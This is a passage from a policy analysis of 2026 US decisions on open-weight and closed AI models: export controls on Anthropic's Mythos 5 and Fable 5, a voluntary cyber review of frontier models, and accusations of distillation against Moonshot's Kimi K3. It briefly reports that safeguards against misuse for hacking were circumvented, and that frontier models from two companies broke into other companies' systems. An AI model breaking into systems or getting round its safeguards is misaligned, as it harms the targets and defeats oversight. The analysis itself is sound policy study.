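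| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo family, including Olmo 3 in 2025 | The institute, with the NSF and Nvidia | 14.8 million, same period |
| IBM | Granite family | IBM | 8.6 million, same period |
| Google | Gemma family, including Gemma 4 in April 2026 | Google | 418 million in 2026, up to August |
| Meta | Llama family, and a new open model in summer 2026 | Meta | 227 million in 2026, up to August |

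The first four rows come from Lambert and Brand. The last two use Hugging Face figures that Rai reports for each company as a whole, so they aren't directly comparable with the first four. Thinking Machines' Inkling is also a 2026 release.

It is fairer to compare models of similar size, because small ones are much easier to download and test. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. The larger gpt-oss model scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, while Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after two months. The Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 for their size.

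Those scores need some discounting because the larger gpt-oss model and Nemotron 3 Super face weak competition in their class, models with 100 to 250 billion parameters. In May 2026, gpt-oss had 37.8 million downloads in that class and the runner-up had 6.1 million. But a good American model of a convenient size also won users in a much more crowded class, where the smaller gpt-oss model led with 68.3 million downloads to 37.6 million for the best Qwen model.

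Only two of the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters were American, and both were versions of Llama 3.1, which dated from July 2024. Gradient Flow blames restrictive licenses and small model sizes for the weak American showing. The small sizes are one consequence of companies selling their best models and publishing lesser ones.

### One startup's choice

Lindy, a San Francisco AI startup with 25 employees, replaced Anthropic's Claude with DeepSeek V4 as its default model in June 2026, after its monthly Claude bill grew larger than its payroll, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Lindy says its costs for running models fell by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses.

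An American open model would probably have saved Lindy most of that money too, because companies that host open models compete on price. But the obvious candidate, gpt-oss, was ten months old by then, and the CAISI and Epoch AI results together suggest that it was clearly weaker than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lindy's whole product is AI, so it would have noticed the difference.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default for its engineers, moving routine jobs like reviewing code and summarizing documents off OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Its AI spending fell by nearly half even as its usage grew. An American open model somewhat behind the Chinese ones might have handled many of those jobs, so customers with routine work are easier to win than those with harder work.

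Many companies may move work to open models. The telecoms company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI work on open models, with a target of 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). At Menlo's average prices, and assuming the workload shares are also token shares, reaching the target would cut AT&T's daily bill from about $21,200 to $13,500, with open models making up 30% of the new bill. If an American open model took over that work, it would spread American AI but reduce American companies' sales.

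### From users to influence

Supporters of open release hope that people who adopt a country's free models will later buy its other technology or follow its standards. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China already benefits from a cycle in which adoption leads to better models, which lead to more adoption. The download and derivative figures fit that account, but they don't show whether people who use a free model go on to buy anything. A direct test would compare companies that adopted Qwen with similar companies that didn't, to see whether the adopters later rented more from Alibaba's cloud.

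The limited evidence can be read in more than one way. Rai notes that Alibaba supplies Qwen through its cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Qwen may be attracting those businesses to Alibaba's cloud, or they may use Qwen because they were already cloud customers. In Ramp's data, 96.4% of the businesses on model-serving platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese open models had evidently not driven those businesses away from American companies by June 2026, but this doesn't show that an American open model would bring those companies new customers.

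Users of hosted models switch fairly readily. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The Chinese company Xiaomi released a model that December and had 27.2% by January 2026. Companies that have adapted a model seem slower to switch. Llama and Gemma each kept about 10% of new derivatives even though Meta and Google had released few models. This is roughly what the economic theory of accumulated experience predicts.

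These numbers measure political influence even less directly. The American legal AI company Harvey built its first in-house model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to the Chinese state newspaper article *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026). The American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026). If Moonshot or Beijing refused to publish the next Kimi model, Harvey and Cursor could keep using their current models while they adapted another developer's.

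Closed models give a government more direct leverage, as the restriction on Fable 5 showed. An open model has to exert influence less directly, such as through programmers' habits or the political slant of its answers. Users can also avoid both countries' models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code.

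## What officials did in 2026 when the two aims collided

In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic cut foreigners off from two closed models. Officials then fought over whether to restrict a Chinese open model, and ended up threatening its developer while defending open models in general. In August the administration left American open-weight models out of a review program for models with dangerous hacking capabilities. These decisions are better evidence of motive than the wording of the Action Plan, because each meant giving something up. The June order took an American company's best products off the world market, which a government that cared only about market share would be unlikely to do. The August exemption covered releases that can never be undone, so dangerous capabilities were probably not the administration's only concern either.

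### A review that nobody has to join

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration, driven partly by fear that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks. Trump had backed away from an earlier version in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

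The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a review in stages. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main electronic spying agency, uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with anyone else. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" for early access, so that the operators of power grids, banks and hospitals can strengthen their defenses. The developer can decline at any point.

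The stated reasons were to protect American computer systems and to keep adversaries from stealing American intellectual property. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. The arrangement is much the same as the staged release Thinking Machines described, with the government choosing some of the early users.

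The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones, so a company planning to publish its weights could apparently have joined on the same terms as OpenAI. A review before release would be worth more for an open model, because the developer of a closed model can still fix or withdraw it later.

Trump added that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing of a model's release or publication. The provision does not ban licensing, because it applies only to that section and the order leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

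### The June 12 directive

On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its strongest models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

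Officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop people from misusing Fable 5 for hacking. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter cited the danger of military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models.

Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the problem too narrow to justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent process first.

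Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control office, BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. As S&P Global (2026) reports, a member asked him about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. Kessler would not confirm the report and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through CAISI.

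Kessler's explanation is the clearest official statement of the nonproliferation rationale in 2026. But he gave it after the decision was made, to members of Congress who were questioning its fairness, so he had a strong reason to describe the decision as a technical judgment.

The directive was the first US export control on an AI model that any company had to obey, because the Trump administration had rescinded the 2025 control on closed weights before it took effect. Commerce regularly sends private letters like this one to stop particular sales of chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented and contrasts it with the "hands off" approach the administration had loudly promoted until then. The essay also says it is unclear why Commerce singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a grudge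 because the Department of War had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February.

The episode helped open models because the directive gave foreign customers a strong reason to want a model that Washington could not switch off. The next day, according to the national security law site Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and marketed it as a model without borders that any business could run on its own hardware. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The directive can't have caused either release, since both must have been in preparation for weeks.

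### Why the law reaches closed models more easily than published ones

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used the second power to require a license for all foreign nationals worldwide, which Mayer Brown says has no precedent.

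Lawyers also disputed whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export. Suppose a Canadian accountant asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet. Anthropic's servers send her an answer, but she never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". In 2016 BIS wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had likewise treated remote use of software as outside the agency's control. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS the power to control remote use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked it.

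Commerce's best reply would be that distillation makes access to a model's answers almost as good as access to the model. The Harvard essay doubts this because of how the export rules treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which they mostly can't. With enough effort, an engineer can work backward from object code to something like the source, yet sharing object code with a foreigner inside the country does not count as an export. Distilling a model takes similar labor, so it is hard to see why the mere possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers an export.

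On June 18, Representative Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) that Commerce's action appeared to be a significant new use of export law and raised questions for the whole industry. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

The Harvard essay says that giving someone a model's weights probably does release the technology, even if that person is an engineer in Anthropic's own office. But the export rules largely don't cover published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on.

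| What a foreigner receives | Do US export rules apply? |
|---|---|
| A private copy of unpublished weights | Probably |
| Answers from a model on the developer's servers | Disputed |
| A copy of published weights | Generally not |

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses nearly all control over them, and the government loses its main legal control at about the same time, which is odd for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights in May, Lutnick would have had little legal basis for his letter. This loss of legal control comes from old rules, which the Harvard essay traces to First Amendment values of free access to information, so it doesn't show what officials wanted in 2026. But it does mean that some of the difference in how they treated open and closed models came from the legal tools they had. Joe Khawam argues in *How Export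 Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that after publication, export controls can work only at particular chokepoints.

The administration had also given up a better tool, the Diffusion Rule's entry for closed weights. Without it, Commerce had to rely on a theory about access that BIS's own past opinions contradict.

### Back on sale in eighteen days

The Commerce Department eased its restrictions in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Restrictions remained on Fable 5 and on everyone not on the list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

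OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a short list of partners that the government had approved, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. OpenAI was not under an export directive but limited the release at the government's request, and Mayer Brown quotes it calling this a "short-term step". Anthropic was therefore not the only closed-model company to lose sales that month, which weakens the idea that the government was acting on a vendetta against it but doesn't explain why only Anthropic received a compulsory order.

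On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, or the risk of their reaching the wrong hands. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks and address them, and to work with the government on protocols for future releases. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

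Officials who had feared misuse could accept that bargain if the safeguards had improved, while those who had noticed customers looking elsewhere could accept it regardless. Lutnick's use of "now" suggests that something had changed, but Commerce published no measurements, and eighteen days is a short time to remove a weakness that Anthropic thinks no company can remove entirely.

The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant in the June order. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next company to cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's path. That is a real threat to a company that sells access, but BIS can do very little about one that has already published its weights.

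### The fight over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish the weights on July 27. The officials who wanted to restrict Chinese models already had their proposals, because they had lost the same argument the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four measures that the administration weighed in 2025:

| Measure | Who considered it | Likely effect |
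|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Commerce | American companies would effectively need a license to use the models |
| Publish a security advisory | NSA and the National Cyber Director's office | American companies would hesitate to use them |
| Issue an order on hosting | White House | American hosts would have to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches |
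| Write supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models | Commerce | Not specified |

Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation killed all four. By July 2026 some of those officials, including Sriram Krishnan, had left, and security hawks had become more vocal. K3 was also almost as good as the American models by then, and cheaper.

The proposals are weak tools for nonproliferation because they all apply to American businesses, and a hacker in another country could ignore them. The hosting order might have done some good, since few people can run a model of K3's size without renting servers, but it was meant to protect the host's customers from a flawed model, not to stop those customers from using the model to harm others. The measures make more sense as a defense against backdoors or as a way to keep Americans buying American models.

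David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, attacked the revived push on July 19. He wrote on X that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios's sources said that every few months those labs or their allies propose another way to ban open models.

Over the following days, senior officials settled on a position that distinguished between open models and how companies make them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, praised legitimate distillation as part of open innovation. But he accused Moonshot of building a "sophisticated internal platform" to distill American models on a large scale, as quoted in Lawfare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft. The US trade representative and a State Department under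 secretary made similar accusations, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Little public evidence supported officials' claim that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable. According to Notebookcheck, a Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable went on general sale on July 1 and K3 appeared on July 16, which left about two weeks to collect Fable's answers and train an enormous model on them. But customers had also been able to use Fable for a few days before the June directive, and Kratsios's accusation was about American models in general, so older ones could have supplied much of the material. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's, although he had a commercial reason to say they had.

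These accusations hardly mentioned K3's hacking ability, although CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint assessment on July 23, four days before the weights were due. The assessment found K3 well behind the best closed models, which might reasonably have reassured an official worried about misuse. But the threats of sanctions came in the same week, and the complaint was that Moonshot had stolen something, which would have applied even if K3 were harmless.

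The threats did not lead quickly to action. Officials gave up on restricting open models as a class, and The Decoder reported that they favored selective bans over blanket ones. On August 5, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) still described policy on Chinese open models as far from resolved. BIS had added nobody to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Diplomacy may explain some of this inaction. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* reports that the White House did not list DeepSeek because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with China, a motive that none of the three rationales covers.

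### The August exemption

On August 4, White House staff showed AI companies the review framework that the June order had called for. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it from people who attended. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after their release. The June order did not distinguish between open and closed models, so officials added the exemption during the two months of drafting.

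The exemption applies to models made by American companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Chinese developers would not have volunteered for review in any case. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

The framework comes closer to requiring weight security for closed models than anything the government has done since the Diffusion Rule. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could access it, and log everyone who did. An American company with an equally capable model could avoid these requirements by planning to publish the weights.

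Every open model is closed until its developer publishes the weights, and some developers host a model for weeks first. The wording doesn't make clear whether the government would treat such a model as closed during those weeks. This matters in practice because Meta plans to publish Muse Spark 1.2.

The definition of a covered model matters more than the sentence about open models "once they've been released", because only a review before release could change what happens to an open model.

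The White House gave no public reason for the exemption. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) observe in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that open models did not yet match the best American ones. They describe an administration trying to reduce security risks without regulating so heavily that it loses to China.

Officials may have meant the exemption to be temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials at the same meeting told companies they might include open models later. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, adds that this could happen if open models made a leap in capability.

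The exemption probably still held in late 2026, since there is no public sign that officials ended it, but only people who have seen the framework could confirm that. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. On October 13, Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* included the question of which models the framework covers.

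### Scoring the decisions

The table compares each decision with what a government acting on a single rationale would have done.

| Decision | Nonproliferation | Lead over China | Market and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2: voluntary review, no licensing | Partly. It targets hacking ability but can't stop a release | Partly. It guards against theft but doesn't ask what China would gain | Fits |
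| June 12: licenses for foreign access | Partly. It restricts a feared capability, but only for foreigners | Mostly fits, though it cut off allies too | Contradicts |
| June 26: partners only, for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | Fits | Fits | Contradicts |
| June 30: requirement withdrawn | Fits if safeguards had improved | Fits if the risk from foreign intelligence had fallen | Fits |
| July: accusations of theft, no ban on Chinese open models | Poor fit. The complaint was about property | Fits | Partly. It defends American companies but leaves customers free to choose Chinese models |
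| August: American open models exempt from review | Contradicts, unless they are far from dangerous | Contradicts, unless they are behind China's | Fits for open models, but burdens the closed ones that earn the money |

A simple tally of the entries would be misleading because some decisions are much more informative than others. Almost any government might have signed the June order, and the June 30 withdrawal is consistent with every interpretation. The June 12 directive and the August exemption are more informative, but they support opposite conclusions.

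The directive is very hard to explain as a pursuit of market share. It took two of the best American models away from paying customers around the world, and it showed foreign governments and companies that Washington could do so again without warning. An official concerned with market share who had heard about the safeguard problem would have asked Anthropic to fix it quietly. The possibility that someone in the government wanted to hurt Anthropic can't be ruled out. If that was the motive, the directive isn't evidence for any of the three rationales.

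The directive is also imperfect evidence that nonproliferation was the aim. A criminal in the United States can hack a hospital just as a foreign one can, but Lutnick's letter would have let the American criminal keep access. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not separate the users the letter covered from the rest. Lutnick named foreign intelligence services as the danger, and they matter most to a government that wants to stay ahead.

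### Two readings of the exemption

The most favorable nonproliferation reading is that officials feared hacking and focused on the models most capable of it. In the summer of 2026 those were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems. American open models were well behind, so putting them through a classified review would have burdened startups and university laboratories and found nothing. Officials could add open models when those became dangerous, as they told the companies they might.

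The order already limited review to models above a threshold of hacking ability, so open models below that threshold didn't need an exemption. The exemption therefore changes the outcome only for open models above the threshold, which are the ones that someone worried about misuse would most want to examine before publication.

A flat exemption is partly defensible because it spares small developers from worrying about whether their models count. They would otherwise have no idea, since the threshold is classified and Axios's sources said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. But officials could have given the same reassurance by publishing a rough threshold, or by exempting any model no better than those already public.

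How strongly the exemption supports the market explanation therefore depends on what officials expected from American open models. Using invented numbers again, suppose a government seeking market share would grant such an exemption 80% of the time. A government concerned with nonproliferation might grant it 40% of the time, to save trouble, if it was confident that no American open model would soon cross the threshold, but only 5% of the time if it expected one to cross within a year. The exemption doubles the odds in favor of the market explanation if officials were confident, and multiplies them by sixteen if they expected a crossing. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released weeks after the meeting, made the confident view harder to hold for open models in general, though not necessarily for American ones.

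The most persuasive market reading is that the review framework favors companies that give their models away. They skip the steps taken by a company that sells access to a frontier model, which waits up to 30 days, locks the model down and lets the government help choose its first customers. This is a real advantage for American open models, which were losing to Chinese ones at the time. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before. The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced the framework, but he had plenty of other things to discuss with them.

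This reading also has a problem, because closed models bring in nearly all the money, and a government trying to maximize American sales would not slow down the companies that make them. The exemption promotes the use of American open models and competition inside the United States. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition, and Sacks had been saying much the same for months. Fear of a domestic monopoly explains the exemption at least as well as nonproliferation or a wish for influence abroad. It also explains the tolerance of Chinese open models in July, which a plan to win customers for American ones does not.

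In other ways, officials did less for open models than the market reading would suggest. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's national security technology strategy, also from August, names 15 critical areas and never mentions open weights. The strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete, so the omission proves little. The White House also largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the review framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies present agreed to an arrangement that their smaller rivals couldn't read. Most open developers learned of the exemption from the press.

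The government was not a single decision maker, though the account above treats it as one. Kessler told Congress that the June 12 letter went out without an interagency review, and that none was required. Trump had assigned the review framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, with Commerce only consulted. So the office that shut down two closed models in June was not among those in charge of the framework that exempted open models in August. The year's two most informative decisions may contradict each other because different people made them.
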